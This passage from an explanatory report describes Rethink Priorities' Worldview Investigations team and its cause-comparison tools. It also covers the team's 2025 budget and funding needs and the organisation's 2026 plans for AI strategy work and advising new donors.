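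The Future of Humanity Institute's closure had little to do with a loss of interest in comparing causes, so the shift to AI does not explain every gap in that research. Rethink Priorities is one of the few organizations trying to fill the gap. Its chief executive, Davis (2025), reported that its Worldview Investigations team had updated a tool that calculates how people with different moral views would divide a budget, built a model of whether AI systems might be conscious, and made the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds might exist by 2050. CEA uses some of Rethink Priorities' models of how movements grow.

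The team's estimated spending for 2025 was $825,000, about a quarter of 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI that year. At the end of September it had $445,000, enough for roughly six months. Davis, who was raising money for the team, estimated that it could use another $2 million by the end of 2026, including $825,000 for research comparing causes. If better comparisons led Coefficient Giving to move 1% of the more than $1 billion it gave in 2025 to something more useful, they would redirect over $10 million, about twelve times the team's estimated spending for that year.

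Rethink Priorities is also moving toward AI. In 2026 it planned a new team on AI strategy and a research programme on how AI systems think about risk. It also planned to compare animal welfare, global health and longtermist work for the new donors it expected, and to advise them personally. Davis hoped to start early that year, before most of the new money arrived. These donors may have the most use for such comparisons, since they have not yet hired staff or built up a list of grantees. Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours would find it much harder to act on a result that did not support their current priorities.
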